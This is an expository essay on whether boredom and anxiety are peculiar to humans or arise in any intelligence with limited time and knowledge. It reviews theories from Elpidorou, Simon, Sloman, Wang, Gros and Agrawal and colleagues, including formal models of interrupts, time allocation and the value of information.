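# Are boredom and anxiety human faculties, or features of any intelligence that works with uncertainty and limited resources?

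## What boredom and anxiety are, and what is in dispute

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something absorbing to do and not finding it. Anxiety is apprehension about a harm that may or may not come. Psychologists study both mainly in people, where boredom prompts them to leave activities that are no longer worth the effort and anxiety keeps them alert to trouble. Any agent that must act with incomplete knowledge and limited time to think will sometimes need to drop a poor activity or look out for danger. Some theorists conclude that boredom and anxiety would arise in anything generally intelligent, including machines. Others think the two words name something much more specific, found only in humans or at most in evolved animals. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "boredom", "anxiety" and "intelligence".

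### Boredom

In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou counts at least five rival theories of boredom. They treat it as an unfulfilled desire, a response to meaninglessness, a wrong level of bodily arousal, a failure of attention, or a state defined by its function. The theories often draw on the same findings, which describe boredom fairly clearly. A bored person finds the situation unsatisfactory (pointless, imposed, too easy, sometimes too hard), struggles to keep attention on it, and may feel time drag. The body can be sluggish, agitated, or alternately both. Above all, the person wants to escape the situation, but has almost no particular alternative in mind. Elpidorou expresses this desire as the command "Do something else!", and he thinks its lack of content may be why boredom leads people into both useful and harmful projects.

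The desire to get out also separates boredom from apathy, which is a loss of motivation. Unlike a bored clerk, an apathetic one can sit in front of a dull form all afternoon without minding.

Elpidorou traces boredom to the relation between an agent and its situation rather than to monotony alone, because repetition can improve rituals, music and comedy routines, and too much new information can bore people as much as too little. On his account, engagement is satisfactory when a person can pay attention to the thing at hand *and* finds the mental effort of doing so acceptable. To be bored, a person must realise, if only as a feeling, that their need for satisfactory engagement is not being met.

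### Anxiety and fear

Someone facing a snarling dog is usually called afraid, while someone who has heard that a dog sometimes gets loose on this road is called anxious. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance*, a review of five anxiety disorders, distinguishes the two by time: fear is a response to an immediate threat, with a surge of sweating, trembling and an urge to escape, while anxiety concerns a possible future threat and shows more in worry, avoidance and tense muscles. According to *The effect of trait anxiety on attentional mechanisms*, an anxious person scans widely, which helps to detect a danger whose location is unknown, whereas a frightened person's attention narrows onto the threat.

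It is less certain how deep the distinction between fear and anxiety goes. *Understanding the heterogeneity of anxiety using a translational neuroscience approach* notes that people use the two words inconsistently, and that it is unclear whether fear and anxiety differ in experience, physiology, behaviour or the brain. Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, tested whether they differ in the brain by scanning 220 adults. On some trials the volunteers watched a countdown from 30 that ended, after 18.75 seconds, in an electric shock, an unpleasant photograph and a sound such as a scream. On others the numbers came in random order and the shock arrived at an unpredictable moment, between 8.75 and 30 seconds in. If fear and anxiety relied on separate brain systems, the two kinds of trial should have engaged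 different regions. Instead, both engaged the same circuit, but with different timing. Activity stayed high throughout the unpredictable wait and came in a burst just before the predictable shock. Certain and uncertain threats therefore still differ as situations and in how responses to them unfold, but it looks doubtful that they engage two separate brain systems.

A second definition of anxiety is more demanding. Belzung and Philippot (2007), in *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective*, note that human psychology often treats anxiety as a reaction to another emotion, as when a person with panic disorder dreads the next panic. An agent can be anxious in this sense only if it can represent its own emotional states, so this definition excludes many animals before any experiment is run. Animal research more often uses a less demanding definition, the anticipation of an uncertain threat, and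 "anxiety" has that meaning from here on unless a theorist adds to it.

### The parts of an emotion

Most researchers break emotions, including anxiety and boredom, into components. One is *appraisal*, the evaluation of a situation against the agent's goals, for example as threatening, novel or controllable. The others are the bodily response, the change in attention, the behaviour or readiness for it, and the feeling, which includes *valence*, the positive or negative character of the state. In people these components usually occur together, so nobody needs to decide which one is the emotion. A worm or a computer program may have some without the others, so whether it counts as anxious depends heavily on which component the questioner treats as essential.

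The psychologist Klaus Scherer, whose theory Belzung and Philippot adopt, describes appraisal as a fixed series of checks: whether something is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or hinders what the organism needs, whether the organism can cope with it, and whether it fits the organism's norms and idea of itself. Full-blown anxiety needs only the first four, and Belzung and Philippot find signs of all four in insects. Their evidence for the coping check is that cockroaches given inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks that they could. If anxiety is defined by appraisal, it is widespread among animals and a machine could plausibly have it.

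Defining anxiety by behaviour would count even more things as anxious, because single-celled paramecia flee from danger. That definition seems too broad, since few people would call a paramecium anxious just because it flees.

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1960s that an emotion is at its core an *interrupt*, a signal that stops current processing and turns the agent's attention to something more urgent. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a chapter from a book that models suffering in computational terms, gives the example of a person who is planning dinner while walking home when a car speeds toward them. Something has to stop the planning and the walking before the person has worked out exactly what is happening. Computer scientists use "interrupt" for a similar signal between processes, so on a simple version of Simon's theory, every ordinary computer has part of what fear is. The chapter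 avoids this conclusion by requiring all the components of an emotion to be present together, though it studies only the computational one.

A bodily criterion excludes any agent without a body. It works badly for boredom, though, because bored people show low, high and mixed arousal, with no single bodily pattern that marks the state. Feeling is the most restrictive criterion and the hardest to check from outside, and some theorists hold that there is no emotion without it. Belzung and Philippot come close to this view for the human form of anxiety. They regard autonoetic consciousness, an awareness of oneself, as essential to it, and they find this awareness only in great apes. Their survey therefore places anxiety either in animals from insects upwards or only in great apes, depending on which component is required.

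### Deciding with too little time

The case for extending boredom and anxiety beyond animals rests on a few ideas from decision theory, which an example can introduce. It is half past two, and an accountant has until five to reconcile a ledger. The work is dull, and her phone shows an unread message from her father's care home.

Suppose that opening the message and then finding her place again takes five minutes, that one message in fifty from the home is urgent, and that missing an urgent one would be as bad for her as losing ten hours of work. The expected loss from ignoring the message is then 600 minutes divided by 50, or 12 minutes. That is more than five minutes, so she should look. If the sender were a shop, with a one in a thousand chance that the message was urgent, the expected loss would be 0.6 minutes and she should carry on working.

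She does not know these numbers, and estimating them would use up the afternoon. *Bounded rationality*, another of Simon's ideas, means choosing as well as possible with limited knowledge, time and computation. An agent with those limits may do better with a quick, rough alarm that prompts it to check than with a careful calculation, even though the alarm will sometimes go off for something harmless, such as a newsletter.

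Her work on the ledger involves an *explore-exploit trade-off*, the choice between using the best known option and trying others that may be better. She can keep matching entries line by line, which she knows will work, or try a spreadsheet formula that might finish the job in ten minutes but might waste half an hour. Trying the formula would be reckless at a quarter to five, but with two and a half hours left it is worthwhile, especially because what she learns will help with next month's ledger.

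Every further minute on the ledger has an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative she gives up by continuing. This cost can rise even if the ledger doesn't change. If a colleague turns up with a more interesting problem, the ledger becomes a worse use of her time, and probably more boring. In Elpidorou's theory, new options change the opportunity cost of the current activity and can make a tolerable activity boring.

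Described this way, boredom resembles a running estimate that the present task takes too much time or effort, and anxiety resembles one that something not yet checked may go badly wrong. Neither estimate depends on feeling anything. One of the central questions in the dispute is whether feeling is therefore inessential to boredom and anxiety, or whether this description leaves out the emotion.

### Three views, and three ways to be the same

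The *general-intelligence view* is that boredom, anxiety and similar states result from reasoning under uncertainty with limited time and resources, so any generally intelligent agent would have them. The *human-faculty view* is that they depend on something particular to humans, such as selfhood, language, culture or an evolved human psychology. The *evolved-animal view* is that animals with bodies and a history of natural selection have these states, whether or not they are human, but that intelligence alone is not enough.

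The general-intelligence view is a very strong claim, because a single generally intelligent agent that is never bored would refute it. People often defend the weaker claim that a machine *could* be bored. Elpidorou, for example, identifies boredom with a role, in the way that a chair is whatever serves for sitting, whatever it is made of. Animals "and even" machines can therefore be bored. But the role includes a need for satisfactory cognitive engagement, and he insists that nobody is bored without wanting more than the situation gives. Nothing in the theory shows that every intelligent agent must have that need.

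The word "same" causes as much trouble as "any", because two agents can share a state in three senses: function, when it does the same job in both; mechanism, when it works the same way inside both; and feeling, when both experience it the same way. Suppose memory is just storing and retrieving information, a toy definition that Elpidorou uses. A person's memory and a phone's then have the same function but very different mechanisms, and hardly anyone thinks the phone experiences remembering. Similarly, one person can argue that machines need a state with the function of anxiety, another can reply that no machine feels dread, and both may be right.

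Even whether two states have the same function depends on how specifically the function is described. Elpidorou observes that "signals an unsatisfactory situation and motivates escape" fits boredom and fear equally well. A looser description fits more agents, but sharing the function then means less. A fair test of the general-intelligence view needs a description specific enough to distinguish boredom from fear, but not so specific that only a human could meet it.

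### What counts as generally intelligent

The remaining term is intelligence, and its definition can settle much of the question without readers noticing. The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". For Wang, insufficiency has three parts. The system is finite, so it has to manage its processing power and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be useless. It is also open, so nobody restricts in advance what it may encounter. Wang means this to be stricter than Simon's bounded rationality, since a merely bounded system could cope by accepting only the tasks it can already handle. Faster hardware would not end the shortage. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (2006), Wang argues that some problems will always require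 more knowledge and resources than a system has.

Compare Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who distil ten psychologists' definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version scores an agent π by adding up its performance over every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing time out of the formula, and call resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them, and if they are not, it would be strange to deny intelligence to an immensely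 powerful machine just because it had computation to spare. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people do not usually regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody could build because it considers every computable environment and every possible future before each action. AIXI has unlimited computation but still faces uncertainty, because it doesn't start out knowing which environment it is in. So an argument that derives anxiety from uncertainty alone would apply to AIXI, but one based on limited thinking time would not.

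Other definitions also leave out scarcity. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measure it with batteries of tests made for people. They test speed, but their definition doesn't include working with scarce resources. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That objection has some force here, because a standard based on humans may count human peculiarities as part of general intelligence.

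Wang's definition makes the general-intelligence view easier to reach. By his definition every intelligent system faces scarcity, so if boredom and anxiety are ways of coping with scarcity, half of the argument follows from the definition. Wang himself goes on to argue that such a system needs emotion. Legg and Hutter's definition requires an added premise about the world, that every agent anyone can actually build will run short of time and computation. They more or less grant that premise, so for real machines the gap between the definitions is smaller than it looks. On either definition, someone still has to show that an agent short of time must cope through something like boredom rather than some quite different method.

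The larger risk in Wang's definition is that defenders of the general-intelligence view could use it to dismiss any machine offered as evidence against them. Under the definition, a system with a fixed set of abilities is not intelligent, however many hard problems it solves. If engineers built a system that outperformed people at almost everything and showed no boredom, a defender could say that it was never really intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should count for somewhat more.

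## Arguments from limited time, knowledge and attention

Hardly anyone disputes that real agents have limited time and knowledge, but it is harder to show that these limits force them to have anything like an emotion. Most attempts build on Simon's (1967) argument in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected that computer programs were nothing like human thinkers, partly because they had no emotions and pursued a single goal, whereas people serve many motives at once. Simon accepted this description and set out to show how an information-processing theory could include emotions and multiple motives. He wanted to explain human behaviour and expressly left aside what computers could do. But few of his premises apply only to people, so other theorists could extend the argument to machines.

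### Simon's interrupt system

Simon treats the human nervous system as a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. He estimates that in a tenth of a second, thinking affects only about seven familiar items in memory. Such a processor can stay organised by arranging its goals in a hierarchy. For example, a person looking for a certain street number walks a block, crosses the road, checks the number and repeats. Walking a block is itself a repeated sequence of steps. When one routine ends, control returns to the routine above it.

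Each routine therefore needs a rule for stopping, and Simon lists four. Someone looking for a chess move can stop when they find checkmate (achievement), when they find a move that wins at least a pawn (satisficing, or settling for good enough), when a set time runs out (impatience), or when every method on a list has failed (discouragement).

Impatience and discouragement come closest to boredom in the paper, but Simon doesn't count them as emotions. Chess programs of the time already had rules of this kind, and he thinks a serial processor can manage several goals "without requiring any special mechanisms to represent affect or emotion". The goals can wait in a queue, or take turns in a fixed cycle, which suits regular needs such as sleep. A queue works if the needs take up only a small part of the available time and each arises early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to start well before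 starvation to leave time for finding food.

A queue of tasks fails when a deadline arrives unexpectedly. Someone who sees a stone flying towards them cannot finish a sum before dodging. To survive, an agent needs a process that checks for trouble almost continuously and can interrupt whatever else the agent is doing. This is Simon's interrupt system, which he identifies with emotion. A single processor is enough, since it can switch rapidly between the task and checking for trouble.

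The three triggers for the interrupt are sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and associations in memory. Simon's example of the last is "anxiety arousal". An association can interrupt without any change in the surroundings. The accountant with the ledger may remember, halfway down a column, that her father fell last month, and reach for the phone.

Simon's argument depends on scarce processing, uncertainty and deadlines together. With enough processors, the agent could deal with every need as it arose. With a complete timetable of future events, it could plan for each one, and without deadlines, it could handle its needs in a queue. Limited time has the largest role, because he introduces emotion only when he introduces deadlines.

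In people, an interrupt replaces the current goals and arouses the body, and Simon supposes that this arousal produces feelings. He studies the change of goals and largely ignores the rest, so his argument shows at most that interrupts in other agents have the same function as emotions in people. He also predicts that interruptions become rarer with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk at the same time and shows less emotion. If Simon is right, a very competent agent in familiar surroundings might hardly ever be anxious.

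### Why robots might have emotions

Sloman and Croucher's *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) extends the argument to machines. It describes emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. When one motive is fulfilled or violated, in reality or in imagination, the processes that serve another can be disturbed. For example, a delivery robot might keep interrupting its route planning because it has imagined its battery going flat.

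Sloman (1990) summarised the paper's argument in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group. An agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a largely unpredictable world, needs mechanisms "which INCIDENTALLY are capable of generating emotional states". On this account, emotions are by-products of useful mechanisms, although the paper's title is easy to read as a claim that robots need the emotions themselves. Simon, by contrast, treats emotion as the useful mechanism when he refers to "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion".

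This difference limits what the argument can prove. If emotion is the interrupt mechanism, every agent that needs the mechanism has emotion and would be vulnerable without it. If emotion is a by-product, every such agent is only capable of emotion. Traffic jams, for example, are a by-product that any busy road network can produce. Nobody designed them or needs them, and a network with enough spare capacity may never have one. A general intelligence with plenty of spare capacity might likewise never be anxious. Sloman's version therefore supports the claim that a general intelligence could have emotions, but not the general-intelligence view's claim that it would. Robots working under pressures like ours would still probably have emotions quite often.

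Sloman adds that an agent can *feel* its emotions only if it also has mechanisms for monitoring itself. The full human range, including nausea and being startled, would also require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he thinks a more or less disembodied intelligence could be sorrowfully disappointed when a mathematical discovery fell through.

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) describes the necessary architecture in more detail, dividing the adult human mind into three layers that run at the same time. One reacts, one deliberates about hypothetical situations, and one monitors and partly controls the agent's own thinking. A fast alarm system can redirect all three. It matches simple patterns, so it is often mistaken, but it can learn.

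Each layer makes different emotions possible. A purely reactive insect could be startled, but apprehension about a risky plan requires an agent that can represent what might go wrong. Humiliation and infatuation involve partly losing control of one's attention, so they require an agent that has some control to begin with. Anxiety, if it means only anticipating an uncertain threat, belongs to the deliberative layer. If the accountant tries to return to the ledger but cannot stop thinking about the care home, her anxiety also involves the monitoring layer.

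Sloman says that relatively "stupid" mechanisms would not need to override the more intelligent parts of a system if those parts were faster and better informed. He also argues that a purely reactive system could in principle behave exactly as a person does by storing a response for every situation, but the brain needed to store them all would probably not fit into the physical universe. So an agent with human abilities has to deliberate in practice, and deliberation brings the capacity for apprehension.

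Even so, Sloman rejects a popular argument that emotions are necessary for intelligence. The neurologist Antonio Damasio observed that some frontal lobe injuries remove both certain emotions and the ability to run one's own life, and he concluded that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman calls this reasoning fallacious. He argues that these emotions and self-management depend on the same mechanisms, so one injury can remove both even if self-management doesn't require the emotions.

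### Knowing what to ignore

An agent must also keep most things out of its thinking. In 1987 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions make this possible by solving the frame problem. Seager explains in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that the frame problem began as a technical difficulty in the artificial intelligence of the 1960s. A program that reasons by formal logic needs facts about what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, such as the fact that dialling a phone number does not alter the number. The list of such facts quickly becomes unmanageable. Logicians have since solved this version of the problem by formalising the rule that things generally stay as they are unless something acts on them.

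The general problem of relevance remains. Any belief has infinitely many consequences, nearly all of them useless, and it seems an agent would have to examine each one to learn which ones it could safely ignore.

De Sousa answers that emotions make a few features of a situation stand out, so that the agent never considers the rest. He says that they "temporarily mimic the informational encapsulation of perception". Encapsulation makes some visual illusions persist. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because what the person knows does not affect the visual system. Similarly, a red warning light seizes a pilot's attention without the pilot reviewing everything they know about aircraft. De Sousa thinks that people learn such responses through "paradigm scenarios", which pair typical situations with normal responses, first as small children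 and later from stories, art and the rest of their culture.

Limited computation is enough to produce this problem. Even in a static world with no deadlines, no agent could work through all the possible inferences. It is not clear that emotion solves the problem, because something still has to recognise that the red light belongs to a dangerous scenario and that a hundred other lights do not, which is the same problem again. Seager admits that nobody can yet say how brains do this, and calls it a big assumption that emotions direct attention to what is actually relevant.

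Seager's examples include GPT-3, an early large language model that named Queen Elizabeth as President of the USA in 1600. Later models handle such questions far better, although their builders did not add an emotion to select what is relevant. Either a machine can learn to select what is relevant without emotion, or training has produced something that nobody designed but that has the same function as emotion, and de Sousa's argument cannot settle which.

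### Starting from scarcity

Pei Wang's definition of intelligence includes working with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *The Emotional Mechanisms in NARS*, Wang, Talanov and Hammer (2016) argue that a general-purpose system needs emotion to work under these conditions. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is Wang's attempt to build such a system. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, describe it as using a single process for both reasoning and learning, with every belief open to revision. NARS cannot pursue every inference, so it has to prioritize some tasks over others. Li (2021), in *Functionalist Emotion Model in Artificial General Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Wang supervised, writes that an emotion module can help the system select tasks, distribute its resources and respond quickly to urgent situations.

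Scarce resources are the main reason for emotion in Wang's argument, and insufficient knowledge explains why a programmer cannot fix the priorities in advance. A useful emotion module shows that emotion, or something called emotion, is one good way to allocate resources. This supports the claim that emotion "can help", which is much weaker than the claim that it is necessary. To show that it is necessary, Wang would have to rule out every scheduler that works in some other way, and tests of NARS alone could not do that.

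In *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen suggests that an agent that knew everything that happens and had unlimited computing power would perhaps not need emotions, because it could always find the best course of action by planning. Real agents meet unexpected events and cannot calculate the consequences of every plan. They do best to commit to one plan instead of jumping between several, and an interrupt lets them reconsider that plan when something unexpected happens. They also benefit from ready-made responses such as fleeing, because an agent that tried to learn about deadly dangers by trial and error would learn too late.

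Hyvärinen's contrast removes both ignorance and limits on computation, so it doesn't show which of them creates the need for emotion. AIXI, an ideal agent that is uncertain about the world but has unlimited computation, helps separate them. It takes any sign of danger into account in its very next choice, and it has no unfinished deliberation to interrupt. Uncertainty alone gives an agent reason to take precautions, but an agent needs an alarm only if it is too busy or too slow to keep reconsidering everything.

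### Boredom and what to do next

These arguments fit anxiety much better than boredom, because a bored person usually faces no emergency and has to find something better to do. Gros (2021) addresses this more directly in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, which asks how an agent should divide its life among activities. He calls this the time allocation problem. The agent cannot calculate the best possible life, because the computing time needed to forecast a chaotic world grows exponentially with how far ahead the forecast goes. Gros thinks an agent can use logic to analyse its options but not to decide which long-term goals to pursue, and that emotions give the options their value.

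He illustrates this with a program that chooses which game to play next and classifies the experience after each game. A game counts as satisfying if the program won, and as challenging if its chance of winning fell very low for a while. A game counts as boring if it went on too long, or if the program's estimated chance of winning stayed high throughout, say above 70%. The program can apply these abstract criteria to chess, Go or similar games without knowing anything about their content.

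The program also has a "character", a fixed set of target frequencies for the three kinds of experience. Its overall experience of each kind *i* is

E(i) = Σ q(α) · E(α, i)

where q(α) is the probability of choosing activity α, and E(α, i) is how often that activity turns out to be satisfying, challenging or boring. The program adjusts the probabilities q(α) until its overall experience matches its character as closely as possible. Suppose that its character is 50% satisfying, 40% challenging and 10% boring. If Go has been 40% satisfying, 60% challenging and never boring, and chess has been 60%, 20% and 20%, then playing each game half the time gives an exact match.

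Gros's argument draws on all three shortages, but scarce time is central, since an agent that could do everything would have nothing to allocate. The state he calls boredom differs from human boredom. The program classifies a game only after finishing it, so boredom cannot make it abandon a dull game halfway, as Simon's impatience would. The program also has a target for boredom and would look for boring games if it had too few. Gros notes that games with a constantly high chance of winning could equally well be called relaxing, and renaming them would not change the program's behaviour.

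With an optional addition, the program can compare its recent experience with its character, so that a run of boring games creates a drive to choose something else. This is closer to boredom and serves part of its function, but it still gives the program no reason to stop in the middle of a game.

Gros claims that an artificial intelligence at or above the human level would need a full range of emotional states, equivalent to ours in function though not necessarily in feeling. His model shows only that a program *could* allocate its time using categories named after emotions, not that it would need to. He himself mentions the obvious alternative, a program that explores its options and then picks whichever earns the most reward. He doubts that a single measure of reward can explain human motivation, but a machine's motivation need not resemble ours.

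### The argument in full

With the details removed, these writers supply the parts of one argument:

1. An agent has several goals and can work on only a few of them at a time.
2. It cannot foresee everything that will happen, and some events demand a response before a deadline.
3. It lacks the time and computing power to reconsider all its options at every moment.
4. An agent in this position needs quick, approximate signals, some to end an activity that is no longer worth its time and others to interrupt an activity when something may be going wrong.
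5. A signal that ends activities in this way is boredom, and one that interrupts them in this way is anxiety.
6. Every generally intelligent agent is in this position.
7. Therefore every generally intelligent agent has boredom and anxiety.

None of them defends all seven steps. Simon argues for the first four for people, and identifies only the interrupting signal with emotion. Most of step 6 follows from Wang's definition of intelligence. Sloman would reject step 5, since he regards emotions as states that the mechanisms can produce. He also describes intelligence as a loose cluster of capabilities with many forms, and cites the termite mound, with its air conditioning and nurseries, as a remarkable achievement made without deliberation.

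### Interrupts without anxiety

Interrupts in ordinary computers pose a challenge to step 5, since nobody thinks that a keystroke makes a laptop anxious. Simon's own example, EPAM, is hardly more emotional. The program modelled how people memorise nonsense syllables from a rotating drum, and it stopped learning one syllable when the drum turned to the next.

Hyvärinen requires all the components of an emotion to be present. This rules out the laptop, but it also weakens the argument, because limited time and knowledge explain only the computational component. The first four steps do not show that an agent would have a racing heart or feel dread.

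Sloman's architecture provides a better answer. Apprehension requires an agent to represent what might happen and to let that prediction disturb what it is doing, which a keystroke does not. This extra requirement is still information processing, so a machine could meet it. It also makes the description more specific. The term "interrupt" alone covers hunger in Simon's theory, and pain and burning desire in Hyvärinen's, but an interrupt caused by the agent's own prediction of an uncertain harm is close to anxiety. Such an interrupt would be useful to an agent that plans ahead under pressure.

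### Agents that can do many things at once

Simon's argument also depends on a processor that does little at a time, which a machine need not have. An artificial agent might assign one process to the ledger and another to the phone. The second could read every message carefully and interrupt the first only when it found a real emergency. The agent could still interrupt itself, but it would not need a rough alarm that goes off before the problem has been identified.

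Simon anticipated part of this objection. He argued that parallel components which depend on one another need a coordinator, and that the coordinator will itself work serially. For example, patting one's head while rubbing one's stomach takes a single supervising program. This argument is convincing for an agent with one body, which cannot flee and eat at once, but less so for software whose parts can work on separate tasks and rarely need to coordinate.

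Another reply is that spare capacity may not last. Gros describes an evolutionary arms race in which each member of a society has to predict the others, who are also becoming cleverer, so all of them must keep improving just to keep up. If artificial agents had to deal mostly with rivals as fast as themselves, they would be short of time however fast they were. Gros leaves open whether this applies to societies of machines. If it does, step 6 would be true of agents in competition, but not of intelligence as such, because a powerful system with an undemanding job and no rivals could be generally intelligent and still have time to spare.

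### How much must the signal resemble an emotion?

Even an agent that is always short of time may manage with signals quite unlike ours. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that emotion is essential to cognition. His example is a car that breaks down in the desert, where a sense of urgency would drive a person to look for a quick fix, while a calm machine might waste time on a proper repair. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* (2018) finds such examples unconvincing, and sees no reason why a robot on Mars would need emotions to choose between priorities and plan alternative routes. Likewise, a machine in the desert could follow the rule "if water is low, take the fastest repair" without any sense of urgency.

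A defender of the general-intelligence view can reply that the rule is the machine's urgency, produced by a different mechanism. This reply is more plausible if many other features of anxiety also follow from the agent's limits, and some do. Hyvärinen argues that an alarm must be hard to ignore, since one that the agent could switch off whenever it was busy would be useless. False alarms also follow, because the only way to eliminate them is to have an alarm that never goes off.

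Seager describes a real case of the dilemma, in which an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. The car's software called for emergency braking at the last second, but that function was turned off because it had so often engaged without good reason.

The same reasoning shows that the signal could vary widely between agents. Hyvärinen points out that no single alarm is best for every agent, since the right sensitivity depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do. An agent that could undo most of its mistakes, or restore itself from a copy, might do best with an alarm that almost never went off. The alarm also need not be irresistible. Sloman's architecture includes a filter that makes interruption harder during urgent and intricate work.

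Boredom is further from what these limits require. A timer that ends a search after ten minutes serves some of the same purpose, and is essentially what Simon calls impatience, but it involves no desire for something more absorbing to do. A running estimate of opportunity cost would be a more intelligent way to decide when to stop, but it could also be just a number, without any such desire.

Anxiety may instead be unpleasant for historical reasons. Hyvärinen suspects that emotional interrupts hurt because they use the pain system, which could already seize an animal's whole attention effectively when more complex emotions evolved. If so, intelligences in general need an alarm, but it doesn't have to be painful as ours is, since an engineer can stop a program with a single instruction.

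## Formal models of boredom, and whether every efficient agent would have it

A running estimate of opportunity cost could prompt an agent to drop a task, but a precise model must specify what the agent loses by carrying on and why the loss grows while the task stays the same. In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the unpleasant feeling of mental effort is a signal of opportunity cost. People can do only a few demanding things at once, and the longer they concentrate on one, the more likely it is that something else would now reward them more.

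The proposal by Kurzban and colleagues competed with an older idea, that mental effort uses up a resource in the brain, perhaps glucose. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) object that vision uses some of the most glucose of any brain function, so recognising faces should tire people more than long arithmetic does, and in everyday life the opposite seems true. They side with Kurzban but want a model that specifies which alternatives a person gives up and explains why boredom and fatigue build up over time. They argue that in both cases, by continuing a task, the person gives up a chance to make better choices later. Boredom signals the value of exploring the world, and fatigue signals the value of stopping to think about what one already knows.

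### The value of finding out

The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward. Its main equation is

Q_VOI(s, a) = Q(s, a) + VOI(s, a)

Here s is the agent's present situation and a is an action it could take. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects from the action, given what it knows now and with later rewards counting for less. VOI(s, a) is the value of information, the extra reward the agent expects because the action may teach it to choose better in future. Q_VOI(s, a) is the sum of the two, and the agent should take the action for which it is highest. On this account, an agent is bored when its current task has a lower Q_VOI than something else it could be doing.

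Agrawal and colleagues then approximate the value of information as a product:

VOI(s, a) = Gain(s, a) × Need(s, a)

Gain is the improvement the agent expects each time it faces the same choice again. To find it, the agent considers each result the action might have, works out how that result would change its later choices, and averages the benefits. A result that would change no choice adds nothing. Need is the number of times the agent expects to face the choice again, with distant occasions counting for less. For a tourist on the last night of a holiday, a new restaurant may be worth trying for the meal, but its value of information is close to zero because the tourist has almost no need. Someone who has just moved to the town has a much higher need, and so has good reason to try the restaurant even though the meal might be bad.

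A small simulation shows how boredom could grow during an unchanging task. One option always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each round, with equal probability, whether or not the agent chooses it. If the agent keeps taking the steady option, its best guess about the other stays at 0, but the range of possible values widens. The chance that the neglected option pays more than 1 is one in four after two rounds and about 40% after sixteen. Checking it eventually becomes worthwhile, even though the steady option is as good as it was at the start, because the agent's knowledge of the alternative has gone out of date. If the value turns out to be high, the agent can switch, and if it is low, the agent has lost very little by checking.

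The equation also explains why both very easy and impossible tasks bore people, because they have nothing left to learn from a task they have mastered and can never learn anything from guessing random numbers. Agrawal and colleagues draw here on experiments by Geana and colleagues, in which people gave up pay to spend time on a more informative task.

An agent can rarely calculate the value of information exactly, because it would have to consider everything it might discover and everything it might then do, so programmers use shortcuts. A common one adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / nᵢ) to the average payoff of each option, where n is the total number of choices so far, nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen option i, and ln is the natural logarithm. After 100 choices, an option tried four times gets a bonus of about 1.5, and one tried 96 times gets about 0.3. This single line of code does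 part of what boredom does, and if that counts as boredom, then boredom is extremely common in software.

### How fatigue differs from boredom

Agrawal and colleagues begin their account of fatigue with replay, a pattern of brain activity found in rats. Some cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, respond when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat stands still or sleeps, these cells often fire in sequences that trace routes through its surroundings, including routes it has never taken. Replay may let the rat work out the consequences of what it has already learned. A running rat mostly uses the same cells to represent where it is, so it has to stop to replay, giving up whatever it could have gained by moving.

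In the model, a moment of replay is worthwhile if

γ^τ · B > (1 − γ^τ) · V

B is the future reward a replay is expected to add, and V is the value of acting at once. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, and τ is the time a replay takes as a fraction of the time for a real step. Rats replay a route about 25 times faster than they run it, so τ is about 0.04. With γ at 0.9 and V at 100, a replay has to add only about 0.42 to be worth the delay. If a replay took as long as a real step, it would have to add about 11.

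When Agrawal and colleagues simulated an agent looking for a reward on a grid, it went through three stages. At first it did not replay past experience, because it knew nothing worth thinking over. Then it replayed often, and once it had learned good routes it stopped. They identify the middle stage with fatigue. The agent replayed less on an easier grid, which fits the common experience that hard tasks are more tiring.

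So fatigue should peak while a person is still working out a difficult task, and boredom should set in after they have mastered it. The accountant would be tired while she was working out how the entries fit together, and bored once she could match them without thinking. But Agrawal and colleagues mention a study by Milyavskaya and colleagues (2019) in which a boring task raised people's ratings of fatigue more than an effortful one did. They suggest that the rating scale, which ran from "fatigued" to "energized", may explain the result, or that the bored participants may have tired themselves by letting their minds wander. Either is possible, but a theory that identifies feelings with hidden quantities can explain away many self-reports that conflict with it.

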